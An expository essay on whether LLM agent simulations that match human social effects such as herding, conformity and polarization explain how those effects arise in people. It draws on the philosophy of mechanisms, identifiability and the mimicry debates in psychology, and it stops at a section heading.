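# Whether LLM agents that reproduce human social effects show how those effects arise in people

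## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers use large language models (LLMs), the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to simulate groups of people. The simulated people chat, vote, trade and pass on rumours. As in human groups, they often conform, settle on shared conventions or split into camps. Social scientists, computer scientists and philosophers of science disagree about whether such simulations can also help explain why people behave in these ways.

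On Reddit, a discussion site where users vote comments up or down, an early vote tends to make later voters vote the same way. This is called the herd effect. In 2024 Yang and colleagues built a simulated Reddit with LLM-driven users and got the same effect. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), a review of the field, reports that the effect was stronger in the simulation than among people.

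A social effect, such as the herd effect, is a regularity in how people behave towards others or because of them. A match is agreement between a simulation's output and human data, and it means little until we know which quantity agrees. Here the simulation matches the direction of the herd effect but not its size.

The result may not explain why people herd. One person might take an upvote as a sign that the comment is good, another might dislike standing apart from the crowd, and a third might see only the comments that the site ranks highest. The simulated users could be following votes for a reason like these, or for one that no person has. Larooij and Törnberg attribute the extra herding to a probable lack of critical filtering in the agents, but this is a guess that vote counts alone cannot confirm.

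### From language model to simulated person

An LLM is a large neural network that takes in text and returns, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that that token comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of web pages, encyclopedias and computer code, adjusting billions of internal numbers so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Then they tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, often with human ratings, so that its output fits what users ask for.

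The hope of learning about people from LLMs rests on the text they are trained on, since ordinary training does not aim to reproduce how people think, vote or choose where to live. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) points out that this text carries traces of how its writers reason, argue, empathize and hesitate, but that Western and English-language writing is heavily overrepresented in it.

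An LLM agent is a language model prompted to act as a person or group member, often with a memory and other agents to interact with. A persona prompt describes whom the model should act as, such as a 34-year-old nurse who distrusts news sites. Researchers write these prompts by hand, generate them with a model or draw them from survey data. An ordinary program around the model records what has happened to the nurse, selects the entries relevant to the present moment and adds them to the next prompt, along with other agents' messages and votes. The model thus receives the nurse's identity, past and company as text. It returns more text, such as a reply or the word "upvote", and the program carries out the action and updates the simulated world.

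In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) borrow the philosopher Frances Egan's distinction between what a system computes and the gloss, or interpretation, that a modeller puts on it. An LLM agent playing a nurse computes probabilities over tokens. The claim that this amounts to a nurse making up her mind is a gloss. It may be apt, but the modeller has to justify it with something other than the computation.

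Simulated societies are much older than LLMs. In a rule-based model, the researcher writes short decision rules and lets many agents follow them. Thomas Schelling's segregation model, from the early 1970s, is the classic example. Households from two groups live in a mixed neighbourhood, and each household moves if too few of its neighbours belong to its own group.

Suppose each household wants at least a third of its neighbours to be like itself. A household with eight neighbours stays put as long as at least three are of its own group, so it is content to be in a local minority. But when a household moves, its former neighbours of the same group have one fewer neighbour like themselves. Some of them then fall below a third and move too, which can prompt further moves. A mixed neighbourhood can end up sharply divided this way, although nobody wanted division.

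Anyone can read Schelling's rule, change the threshold and run the model again. LLM agents lack that transparency. A researcher can write into the persona prompt that the household would rather live among its own kind, but how the model interprets that sentence depends on its training. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, describe this as a change from executing a fixed policy to interpreting a description in words. But LLM agents can converse, refer to their past and give reasons, and social scientists had long complained that rule-following agents do none of this.

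### What counts as a mechanism

Many philosophers of science think that asking why people herd or segregate means asking for a mechanism. They widely accept Stuart Glennan's minimal definition, which says that a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts "whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for" it. In the greenhouse effect, for example, the parts are the sun, the Earth and certain gases. Sunlight passes through the gases and warms the Earth, the Earth gives off infrared radiation, and the gases absorb that radiation, which keeps the heat in.

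Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model of a mechanism must meet a further condition to explain anything. Its variables must plausibly correspond to the real mechanism's components, activities, properties or organization, and the dependencies between those variables must plausibly correspond to the causal relations between components. A model that only reproduces the mechanism's inputs and outputs is a phenomenal model, which describes the effect without explaining it.

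Kaplan and Craver wrote about neuroscience, and their requirement calls for only some detail about the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) rejects the reading that a model must include every detail, or that more detail always makes an explanation better. Other philosophers reject the requirement itself. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2014) argues that a mathematical model can explain without fitting the mechanists' framework. She appeals to "minimal models", which explain by showing why systems with very different parts behave alike. If she is right, a simulation could help explain a social effect without copying what goes on in people.

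In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), Craver points out that two sticks with logarithmic scales can do multiplication. Each stick has every number n marked at a distance of log n from its left end, so the 1 is at the very end. Because log(a × b) = log a + log b, adding lengths multiplies numbers. To find 2 × 3, a person lays the left end of one stick against the 2 on the other, then reads the number on the second stick opposite the 3 on the first. That number is 6, which is marked at 0.301 + 0.477 = 0.778. The sticks give the right answer, but most people multiply differently, using memorized tables and carrying digits.

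Checking more products would not help, because the sticks and the person give the same answer every time. The person's mechanism is therefore unidentifiable from the products alone, meaning that they are not enough to distinguish it from other possible mechanisms. Evidence about where each method runs into difficulty might be more useful. People slip on 7 × 8, while the sticks get hard to read after the second or third digit.

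The example of the sticks fits the LLM case, except that a social effect has parts at more than one level. In the herd effect, the parts at the group level are the users, and their organization includes who sees which comment and when. The parts one level down are each user's attention, memory, and beliefs about what other people think. Zhao and colleagues accept that modellers may leave the lower level unspecified if their question does not need it. So a simulation could in principle get the group level right with agents whose internal workings are unlike any person's. Whether it does depends largely on whether the agents respond to their neighbours as people do, both in the cases that researchers checked and in the ones they did not.

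### Three claims that a match may support

When a simulation matches human data on some quantity, researchers may take the match as support for a claim about prediction, generation, or shared causes. Each claim needs different evidence.

The prediction claim is that the simulation's output will match what people do, on that quantity, in some range of conditions. It doesn't have to explain what causes the behavior. A barometer predicts the weather without producing it, and in another of Craver's examples, a good model of a rooster's daily rhythm predicts the sunrise. The proper test is to compare the output with human data that wasn't used to build the simulation. The simulated Reddit would pass such a test on the direction of herding but fail it on the amount.

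The generation claim is that the simulation can produce the effect. It comes from the tradition of Schelling's model. Epstein (1999) set out the method, which is to place a varied population of agents in a suitable environment, let them interact by simple local rules, and see whether the large-scale regularity grows "from the bottom up". A model that produces the regularity this way has generative sufficiency. Epstein's motto is that anyone who has not grown a regularity has not explained it. Failing to grow an effect counts against an explanation, but growing it does not show that people produce it in the same way.

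Schelling's own model illustrates the gap. It shows that mild preferences are enough to divide a neighbourhood. According to Larooij and Törnberg, critics object that it leaves out structural racism, white flight and redlining (the refusal of lenders to serve certain districts), which are the leading explanations of why real neighbourhoods divided. Both sides can be right, because the model is a how-possibly explanation, which describes how an effect could arise, while the critics want a how-actually explanation, which describes how it does arise. Craver, who draws this distinction, places a range of "how-plausibly" models in between, according to how well they fit what is already known about the parts. Zhao and colleagues have turned that middle range into a four-level Mechanism Plausibility Scale for LLM simulations.

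The shared-cause claim is that people and the simulation produce the effect by the same mechanism, at some stated level. This is the how-actually claim, and Kaplan and Craver's condition requires a mapping from parts of the simulation to parts of the human case, with some reason to think the mapping is true. That condition is harder for LLM simulations to meet. Schelling's critics could attack his mechanism because he had written it down, but an LLM simulation can produce an effect even though nobody, including its builders, can say which rule the agents followed. At the level of the individual, then, it may not even be a how-possibly explanation, since it offers no possible mechanism to examine.

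None of the claims guarantees the others. Schelling's model generates segregation but does not predict the map of any particular city. A weather model can have the physics right and still fail to predict rain two weeks ahead, because small errors in its starting data grow. The sticks predict every product, but their workings have nothing in common with how a person does sums.

The difference matters most when someone wants to intervene. Suppose a platform considers hiding vote scores for a comment's first hour. If people herd because they read scores as a sign of quality, hiding them should weaken the effect. If they herd because the site puts high-scoring comments at the top, hiding the scores but keeping the ranking may change little. Zhao and colleagues' claim that phenomenal models cannot test such counterfactual cases at all seems too strong, since the sticks give the right answer for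 products nobody has tried on them. Craver's view is easier to defend. He holds that phenomenal models can be used to answer some what-if questions, and that a true account of the mechanism can be used to answer more, because it also shows when the familiar pattern will break down.

### What believability can show

Much of the evidence for LLM simulations has been weaker than any comparison with human data. Larooij and Törnberg searched the literature in March 2025 and found 35 studies that used several interacting LLM agents to try to reproduce human social behaviour. In 22 of them the main form of validation was subjective, and 15 used no other kind. Subjective validation here means either that judges decide whether the agents seem believable, or that the researchers observe that the outcome resembles a well-known social pattern without measuring how closely. The judges may be experts (often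 the researchers themselves), paid online workers, or another LLM.

One person did all the coding for the review, and the field has grown a great deal since. The review also reports progress, because about half of the studies made some comparison with outside data, which older rule-based work often did not do.

Believability bears mostly on a small part of the generation claim. If judges find that an agent's remarks fit its persona and memories, they have some evidence that an LLM can produce person-like talk, but none yet about the group. Zhao and colleagues found that papers often treat evidence about single agents as if it supported claims about what emerges from many of them. A resemblance to a known pattern, such as the rise of echo chambers, bears on generation more directly because it concerns the group. Neither practice quantifies the agreement between the agents and people, so both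 give little support to a prediction claim.

LLMs can also now produce believable conversation. Taillandier and colleagues cite a version of the Turing test in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and has to pick out the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, in 73 per cent of cases. Computational analysis is better than judges at telling the two apart, and statistical comparisons show that LLM replies tend to be longer, more polite and more articulate than human ones.

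A judge's finding that an agent is convincing does little to support the shared-cause claim, because the judge sees only the agent's output, and very different mechanisms can produce convincing output. Larooij and Törnberg extend this criticism to studies that do use human data. A researcher who builds a simulation to learn how a ranking algorithm affects users gains little by showing that the simulated posts read like real ones. The researcher needs to check how what users see affects what they share, because that is the process the simulation is meant to represent.

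## Why the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms

Suppose a researcher makes that check and finds that an early upvote changes what the simulated users do as much as it changes what people do. Even if people herd because they read votes as a sign of quality, this match would not show that the simulated users herd through the same mechanism.

An LLM agent can reproduce a human social effect without producing it the way people do. Birds and jets both stay in the air, but jets don't flap their wings. Logicians call inferring a mechanism from an effect it would produce "affirming the consequent", and it can lead to a false conclusion when another mechanism can also produce the effect. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) describes a version of this mistake called the ascription fallacy, in which someone sees a machine perform as well as people do, assumes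 that it computes as people do, and then explains its output with a theory about people.

Social scientists more often infer in the other direction, from agents to people. A researcher writes persona prompts telling agents to care about fitting in, sees the agents herd, and concludes that people herd because they care about fitting in. To be valid, this argument also needs the premise that nothing else would have produced the herding. Explaining an effect therefore mostly means ruling out rival explanations, and a match between agents and people supports one explanation only to the extent that its rivals would not have predicted the same match.

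### When data can separate two mechanisms

Statisticians have an exact way to ask whether an experiment could rule out a rival. They start with a list of candidate mechanisms and a design, which fixes what the researchers do to the participants and what they record. Each candidate m gives some probability, P(y | m), to every record y that the experiment could yield. Two candidates are observationally equivalent under that design if they give the same probability to every possible record. (The simulation literature often calls this equifinality.) A mechanism is identifiable if no rival on the list is observationally equivalent to it:

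m is identifiable if, for every rival m′, P(y | m′) differs from P(y | m) for at least one record y.

Identifiability therefore depends on the experiment's design, and a record of mistakes might distinguish the logarithmic sticks from a person when the answers alone cannot. It also depends on the list of candidate mechanisms, since a mechanism can stop being identifiable when somebody thinks of a new rival. Adding participants does not change identifiability, because a larger sample only gives a better estimate of how often each record occurs, which does not help if both candidates predict the same frequencies.

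### Two populations that conform equally often

Conformity is an example simple enough to work out in full. Suppose a share f of other people make some choice, and we want to know whether a given person will make it too.

In population A, each person has a fixed threshold and conforms whenever f is at least that high. The thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so someone with a threshold of 0.2 will join a small minority, while someone with a threshold of 0.9 needs near unanimity. In population B, everyone is identical and chooses at random each time, conforming with probability f.

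When f is 0.5, half of population A have thresholds of 0.5 or lower, so half of them conform. In population B, each person has an even chance of conforming, so about half do. Average conformity is f in both populations at every value of f. If real people were like A, a simulation made of B agents would still match their average.

The two populations match in more than their averages. If the researcher picks participants at random and observes each of them once, each participant conforms with probability f, independently of the others, in either population. Every possible record therefore has the same probability under A as under B, so observing more people in this way would not help to tell them apart.

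Observing each person ten times would distinguish A from B. At f = 0.5, a member of A conforms in all ten trials or in none, so the individual rates are all 0 or 1 and their standard deviation is 0.5. In B, people's rates differ only by chance, and the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 0.16. Anyone who conforms in some trials but not others cannot belong to A, and a member of B has only a 1 in 512 chance of giving the same answer in all ten trials.

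Changing f can also distinguish the populations if the researcher tracks individuals. If f rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the 30% of people in A with thresholds between those values start to conform, and nobody stops. In B, each choice is a new draw, so 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of people conform at 0.6 after not conforming at 0.3, and 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% do the reverse. Both averages rise by 30 percentage points, so a researcher who compared only the treatment effect (the change in the group's average) would see no difference between the populations.

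| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Average conformity at f = 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation of individual rates, ten trials at f = 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.16 |
| Change in the average when f rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | +30 points | +30 points |
| People who start conforming | 30% | 42% |
| People who stop conforming | 0% | 12% |

Repeated trials cannot rule out every rival mechanism. In a population C, everyone decides by lot whether to conform on the first trial and then repeats that answer out of habit. While f stays fixed, no number of trials will separate C from A, since in both a share f of the people always conform and the rest never do. Raising f separates them, because 30% of A change their answer and nobody in C does. Even a researcher who has concluded that people have fixed thresholds may not know whether they conform because they trust other people's judgement or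 because they dislike standing out. Making the choices private might separate those two explanations.

These differences don't always average out across a group. Suppose 100 people choose in rounds, each responding to the share f of the whole group that conformed in the previous round, and 50 conform at the start. In population A, the 50 people with thresholds below 0.5 keep conforming and the other 50 keep refusing indefinitely. In population B, the number who conform goes up or down by about five people each round until it reaches 0 or 100, which takes about 140 rounds on average. It then stays there, because f is 0 or 1. A researcher who used B agents to simulate A people would match the human response to any given f but wrongly predict that a permanently divided group will become unanimous.

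### Two older disputes in psychology

Psychologists ran into this problem decades before LLMs. In the 1970s they disagreed about how the mind stores a visual image. Some thought it uses a spatial format, something like a picture, while others thought it uses abstract propositions, such as "the knight attacks the king."

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not show what format mental images have. A theory of the format predicts nothing until it also specifies the processes that use the representation. Anderson assumed three such processes: an encoding process E turns what a person sees into an internal representation, a transformation T turns one representation into another, and a decoding process D turns a representation into a response.

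Now suppose that a rival theory uses a different format, and that g translates each representation in the first format into one in the second. No two representations may share a translation, and there must be a computable way back, g⁻¹. The rival can then copy the first theory by the following recipe:

- To encode, apply E and then g.
- To transform, apply g⁻¹, then T, then g.
- To decode, apply g⁻¹ and then D.

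Each g⁻¹ undoes the g before it, so the rival gives the same response to every stimulus. It also goes through the same steps in the same order, so it can match reaction times if each of its steps takes no longer than the original's. Anderson acknowledged that this might require assuming faster operations in the rival, but he thought too little was known about the brain to rule that out.

He applied the argument to an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or a mirror image. An imagery model might store the letter as a grid of ones and zeros, turn the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compare it with a stored copy. A propositional model might instead list the letter's lines, their lengths and their angles to its main axis. To follow the recipe literally, the second model would have to rebuild the grid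 at each step, turn it and convert it back into a list. But adjusting the angles in the list has the same effect. Both models then take longer over letters that are tilted further.

Anderson thought that parsimony and efficiency could narrow the choice of theories, and that decisive physiological data could settle it. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that the theorem did not show even that behaviour alone cannot distinguish representations, because different representations can produce qualitatively different performance. The disagreement seems to depend on how freely a theorist may choose the processes. If any compensating process is allowed, a theory with a different representation can nearly always produce the same behaviour, but known limits on speed or memory would exclude many such theories.

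Researchers have a good deal of freedom to adjust LLM simulations. If the agents herd too much, a researcher can reword the persona prompts, shorten the memory or switch to another model until the agents herd about as much as people do. Any of these changes could make up for a difference between how the agents and people make choices.

The other dispute ended better. In 1966 Saul Sternberg had people memorize a short list of items and then say whether a given item was on it. Their reaction times rose in a straight line with the list's length, and Sternberg took this to mean that people search their memory serially, one item after another. Many psychologists came to treat a straight line as the signature of serial processing.

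Townsend (1990) explains in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that a linear rise in response time with the number of items mainly shows that capacity is limited. Suppose checking one item takes 40 milliseconds. A serial system needs 120 milliseconds for three items. A parallel system that divides its capacity equally gives each item a third of it, so all three finish together after 120 milliseconds. The two systems' total times match for any number of items. This example has no randomness, but theorems from the 1970s show that serial and parallel models can also mimic each other across wide classes of models whose times vary from trial to trial.

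Psychologists found experiments that distinguish serial from parallel processing. In one, every item in a display is a target, and the participant has to report whether there is any target. A serial system can answer after examining one item, so its average time stays the same however many targets there are. Many parallel systems process all the items at once and answer when the first is finished, which is likely to happen sooner when there are more targets.

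In another experiment, participants see five items either all together for 200 milliseconds or one after another for 200 milliseconds each. A serial system has only about 40 milliseconds per item when they appear together, so its accuracy should fall, while a parallel system has 200 milliseconds per item either way. The experiments with this design that Townsend cites favoured parallel processing.

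Another method slows two parts of a task, separately and together, to test whether they run in series or in parallel. If each delay alone adds 50 milliseconds, both together add 100 in a serial system. They add less in a parallel system that has to finish both parts, because the delays overlap. *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces*, a study of face perception, uses a method derived from this one.

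Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still called serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart" by experiment. Townsend also complained that researchers kept reading straight response-time lines as proof of serial search for years after the flaw was known, some of them on grounds of parsimony. The convention of describing a process "as if serial" tends to become accepted as fact. Similarly, a description of agents as behaving "as if" they wanted approval could easily become an accepted claim that they do want it.

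### How far a match should move belief

Most comparisons between simulations and people are less clear-cut than these. A rival mechanism would probably produce the same match, or probably wouldn't, so the match can be stronger or weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the match should change our confidence in that mechanism.

Say that a researcher starts with a probability of 0.2 that people and the simulation share a mechanism. If they do, a match on some human result has a probability of 0.9. If they don't, one of the rival mechanisms is at work, and suppose that the match would then have a probability of 0.8. After seeing the match, the researcher should believe in a shared mechanism with probability

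(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22.

The match has barely moved belief. Now suppose that the rivals would have produced it with a probability of only 0.1:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

The numbers are invented, but the two cases differ only in how likely a match was under the rival explanations, and that difference is enough to turn a match from a hint into fairly good evidence. It would take 19 independent weaker matches to provide as much evidence as one stronger match. When the rival explanations also predict a match, a failure is more informative than a success. In the first case, a failure would have cut the researcher's belief from 0.2 to 0.11.

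A reported match is hard to interpret without some idea of how easily it could have failed. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit*, made this complaint about psychology, where a theory with adjustable parameters often won support by fitting data closely. They argued that a close fit doesn't show what range of results the theory could not fit, how firmly the data ruled out those results, or whether any of them had been likely in the first place.

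Critics offered Kepler's work as one of several counterexamples to Roberts and Pashler, who replied in *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* that it was a case of good practice. It was clear which observations Kepler's theory excluded, so the data might well have contradicted it. Vanpaemel (2020) similarly argues, in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, that a theory gains strong support only from a test it could plausibly have failed. According to Bonifay, Cai and colleagues, when a model tends to fit many possible patterns of data, its good fit to one of them is more likely to be misleading than informative.

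These demands are hard for LLM simulations to meet. Nobody can tell which results an LLM would be unable to produce under some prompt, and researchers seldom report the prompts they tried and dropped. Noisy human data make things worse. If an experiment puts human conformity at 50%, give or take 20 points, agents that conform 35% of the time and agents that conform 65% of the time both match it.

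The simulation that best matches human behaviour also may not have the most human mechanism. Yarkoni (2017) points out that the model closest to the true process is often not the best predictor. A complicated model, even a correct one, can fit chance features of the data, and a cruder, psychologically implausible model may then predict new cases better.

### Whether hard tasks leave only a few mechanisms

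This would matter less if few mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, and Cao and Yamins make a serious argument that this is the case for hard tasks. According to their contravariance principle, the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it and the more alike those systems are likely to be.

Part of the argument is logical. If one task counts as harder than another when every system that can do the first can also do the second, then the systems that can do the harder task are a subset of those that can do the easier one. Many networks could learn to distinguish a circle from a square on a plain background, but far fewer could sort photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories, and those few may have to do it in similar ways. In the Bayesian calculation, a hard task lowers the probability that a rival mechanism would match the behaviour.

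The evidence comes from neuroscience, where researchers train an artificial network on a task such as recognizing objects, without using brain data, and then test whether weighted sums of its units' activity predict the responses of real neurons. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, report that networks which are better at the task also predict brain responses better, and that this holds for sight, hearing and language. In many cases, the early layers correspond to early brain areas and the later layers to later ones. Nobody designed these networks to resemble brains in this way, so a natural explanation is that networks and brains share a solution to the task.

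Yamins and Nayebi also prove theorems that make the principle precise for certain networks. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear formula, with a constant added, turns one's activity into the other's. Strong alignment means that individual units correspond one to one, up to a change of scale. One theorem applies to two networks that are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers. If a layer of the first network has d units, and the task requires at least m units that make a real difference there, then at least a fraction m/d of the layer's units must match units of the second network one to one. By another theorem, if two minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task and are weakly aligned at the last layer, they are weakly aligned at every earlier layer as well.

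This is the best reason to think that a match in behaviour could reveal something about mechanisms, but the theorems don't carry over easily to LLM agents because they concern minimal networks with similar architectures. If the task needs 80 units and the layer has 100, the bound guarantees that 80% of the units correspond. If the layer has 1,000, it guarantees only 8%. An LLM is vastly larger than any one social effect requires, and it is built very differently from a brain, which has to work within a tight energy budget.

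The informal argument also has a gap, because even a small number of solutions may be very different from one another. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how the nervous system controls movement, raises this objection. The few solutions to hard tasks may turn out to be similar, but researchers have to measure whether they are.

Most social effects are easy to reproduce. Any agent that is somewhat more likely to upvote after an upvote will reproduce the direction of the herd effect, and populations A and B both reproduce average conformity exactly. By the logic of contravariance, these matches are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A better test would run the same agents, with the same prompts, through many effects and conditions and require them to match the size of each effect.

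A defender can reply that an LLM has learned to predict an enormous variety of human writing, including arguments, votes, apologies and changes of mind. Few mechanisms could do that, so perhaps the ones that can must resemble the mechanisms in the writers.

The two populations show why this need not be so. Suppose a model trained on text by members of population A predicts their behaviour perfectly. At f = 0.5, it predicts that an unknown member will conform with probability 0.5. An agent that acts on a random draw from this prediction makes its first choice exactly as a member of B would. Suppose it conforms, and the program adds this choice to the next prompt. The prediction then changes, because any member of A who conformed at 0.5 must have a threshold of 0.5 or lower and will conform again whenever f is at least 0.5. From then on the agent is as consistent as a member of A. For any sequence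 of values of f, the agent is as likely to make a given series of choices as a randomly chosen member of A.

An experiment that only asks one question after another could not distinguish this agent from a person in A. But the person had a threshold before the first question, while the agent had none, and its apparent threshold formed as the record of its answers grew. A researcher can expose the difference by deleting the record, which is impossible with a person, and asking the first question again, since the agent may now answer differently.

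The defender is still partly right. To predict this well, the network must contain something that works as an estimate of the threshold and becomes more precise with each answer. A hard prediction task may well force a model to track the causes of people's behaviour, and it would be worth looking inside the model for such an estimate. But tracking a cause doesn't make a model subject to it, just as a weather model isn't subject to the air pressure it tracks.

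Training on human output also weakens the evidence from varied tasks. The calculation that made 19 weak matches equal to one strong match assumed that they were independent, but an LLM agent's matches may have a common source. Its training text may describe all 19 effects, and an agent that draws on those descriptions, instead of following its neighbours, would reproduce them together. The later matches would then add almost nothing to the first. Da Pelo and colleagues make a related objection about Centaur, a language model that its developers trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. The goal of that training was to match human choices, so one should expect a match whether or not the mechanism is human. Varied tasks help rule out rival mechanisms only if no single rival, such as recall of training text, would reproduce the human results in all of them.

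## Different models that produce the same social effect

Populations A and B are toy cases, but researchers who model real social trends face the same problem. Epstein's motto doesn't specify how many ways an effect can be grown. In a method called inverse generative social science, a program searches for different sets of rules that produce a given effect.

### Four rules for one trend in drinking

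In 2019, Vu, Probst and colleagues, in *Toward inverse generative social science using multi-objective genetic programming*, applied the method to alcohol use in the United States. Their target came from a national survey: the share of people who drink, how many days a month they drink and how much they drink per day, for men and women separately. They started a simulation in 1979 with 1,000 agents resembling the US population and ran it for 15 years. Each agent's disposition to drink depended on four variables, all between 0 and 1:

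- payoff, the pleasure the agent gets from drinking
- the descriptive norm, how much the agent thinks others drink
- the injunctive norm, how acceptable the agent thinks drinking is to others
- autonomy, how far the agent disregards both norms

The original rule, which human modellers had written, was

disposition = autonomy × payoff + (1 − autonomy) × √(injunctive × descriptive).

A fully autonomous agent drinks for pleasure, while an agent with no autonomy follows the norms. The program took this rule apart and recombined its pieces, with a few other operations, into new rules. It kept 450 candidates at a time for 50 generations, favouring rules that fitted the survey well and were short. Eight rules survived because no other rule beat them on both counts. After the researchers had retuned the parameters for each, four fitted almost equally well. With the algebra simplified, they are:

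| Rule for the disposition to drink | Norms it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| payoff² × (autonomy + 1) | none | 0.395 |
| payoff² × (autonomy + √(√(√descriptive + injunctive) + descriptive)) | both | 0.407 |
| payoff² × (autonomy + √(√(autonomy + descriptive) + descriptive)) | descriptive | 0.412 |
| payoff² × (autonomy + √(autonomy + payoff)) | none | 0.427 |

The error is the average gap between the simulated and surveyed figures, divided by a tolerance that allows for survey error and the model's own imperfections. All four had much lower errors than a rule based on payoff alone, which had an error of 1.118.

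The four rules differ in whether people's drinking depends on their ideas of what others do (descriptive norms) and approve of (injunctive norms). Vu and colleagues concluded that a model needs descriptive norms to bring the error below 0.5, but two of the rules, including the best, do so without them. They were more cautious about injunctive norms, judging the gap between the first two rules too small to rule those out.

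The nested square roots help explain why such different rules fit similarly well. For an agent whose autonomy and injunctive norm are both 0.5, lowering the descriptive norm from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the disposition to drink by only about 2.5% under the second rule, so the descriptive norm has little influence even though the rule includes it. The trends were also easy to fit, since a straight line approximates them fairly well. The choice of rule would still matter to a health department, because a campaign to correct exaggerated ideas of how much other people drink can work only if those ideas affect drinking, and under the first rule they don't.

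Later searches found more candidate explanations. Vu, Buckley, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Multiobjective genetic programming can improve the explanatory capabilities of mechanism-based models*, found three competing explanations of US drinking between 1980 and 2010. Vu, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Can Social Norms Explain Long-Term Trends in Alcohol Use?*, studied New York State, where the trends are more varied, and ended with 157 model structures. These did not all fit equally well, but each was kept because no other structure fit the data better for both men and women and was also simpler.

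Vu and colleagues singled out one model that fitted both sexes well and also did well on held-out data from 2011 to 2015. But it has the strange implication that people with little autonomy are less inclined to drink the more they think others drink. They could not tell whether this was a discovery or an artefact, and wanted better data on how autonomy varies among people. Epstein (2023) likewise argues in *Inverse Generative Social Science* that when several models produce the same pattern, researchers need new data or experiments on individuals to choose between them.

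### Polarization from different kinds of agent

Rule-based modellers have several explanations of polarization. In bounded-confidence models, as *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) describes them, agents adjust their opinions only when they interact with agents whose opinions are close enough to their own. Suppose six people hold the opinions 0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, and in each round everyone moves to the average of all opinions within 0.15 of their own. After one round they are at 0.175, 0.25, 0.325, 0.675, 0.75 and 0.825. After two rounds, three people are at 0.25 and three at 0.75, and they stay there because the two groups are too far apart to influence each other. If everyone had instead averaged all opinions within 0.5 of their own, all six would have been at 0.5 after two rounds.

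Robert Axelrod's 1997 model makes influence depend on similarity. Each agent has a list of cultural traits, and the more traits two neighbours share, the more likely one is to copy a new trait from the other. Neighbours with nothing in common never interact, so the population can stop changing while its regions still have different cultures. Other models add repulsion, which makes agents move away from opinions too far from their own.

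Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, gave their agents no rule for changing opinions. They assigned 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents positions on a five-point left-right scale, with 40% neutral. In each round, an agent wrote down reasons for its opinion, chose whether to talk to a contact or a stranger, tried to persuade that agent, and then reported its own opinion in light of the messages it had received. The neutral share fell to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control, and the rest divided into a left and a right camp. Agents increasingly talked to agents who agreed with them.

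| Model | What each agent does | Why camps form |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded confidence | Averages the opinions near its own | Agents stop hearing distant opinions |
| Similarity-based influence | Copies traits, mostly from similar neighbours | Neighbours with nothing in common stop interacting |
| Repulsion | Moves away from distant opinions | Opponents drive each other apart |
| Piao and colleagues' LLM agents | Argues, reads arguments and reports an opinion | Agents seek out those who agree, but the rule for changing opinions is unknown |

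Piao and colleagues argue that their agents polarize as people do because they follow the same mechanisms. One of these is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret messages in line with what one already believes. To test for it, they prompted some agents to have this bias, and polarization rose. This shows the effect of adding the bias, but not that the other agents already had it. Their observations of agents without the prompt are better evidence. Those agents became more extreme after hearing from more radical allies, and sometimes after hearing from opponents. But a rule-based model with attraction to allies and repulsion from opponents could produce the same result.

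Another of their experiments revealed an influence that none of the rule-based models contains. They paired agents that already agreed and let them talk for one round. Right-leaning agents occasionally switched to the left, but left-leaning agents never switched to the right. In a bounded-confidence model, an agent that hears only its own opinion keeps it. Piao and colleagues traced the drift to agents whose statements contradicted their assigned opinions, and made every agent check its output for consistency and rewrite it if necessary. The camps then came out balanced, as they tend to be among people. The fix is sensible, but the researchers introduced it to remove this mismatch, so the resulting balance is little evidence of how people divide.

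*Agent-based Modeling* (2026) reports that Chuang and colleagues' networks of LLM agents drifted towards consensus rather than polarizing, unless the researchers induced confirmation bias. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* attributes the drift to the model's strong tendency to produce accurate information, which persisted whatever persona the agents played. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes a study of debates in which agents converged because of an asymmetry in how they accepted and rejected each other's positions.

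LLM agents may still be better predictors than bounded-confidence models. According to *Agent-based Modeling*, a 2025 study found that they tracked observed polarization more closely. This does not yet show that polarization has the same causes in the agents as in people.

### Network growth and the names of users

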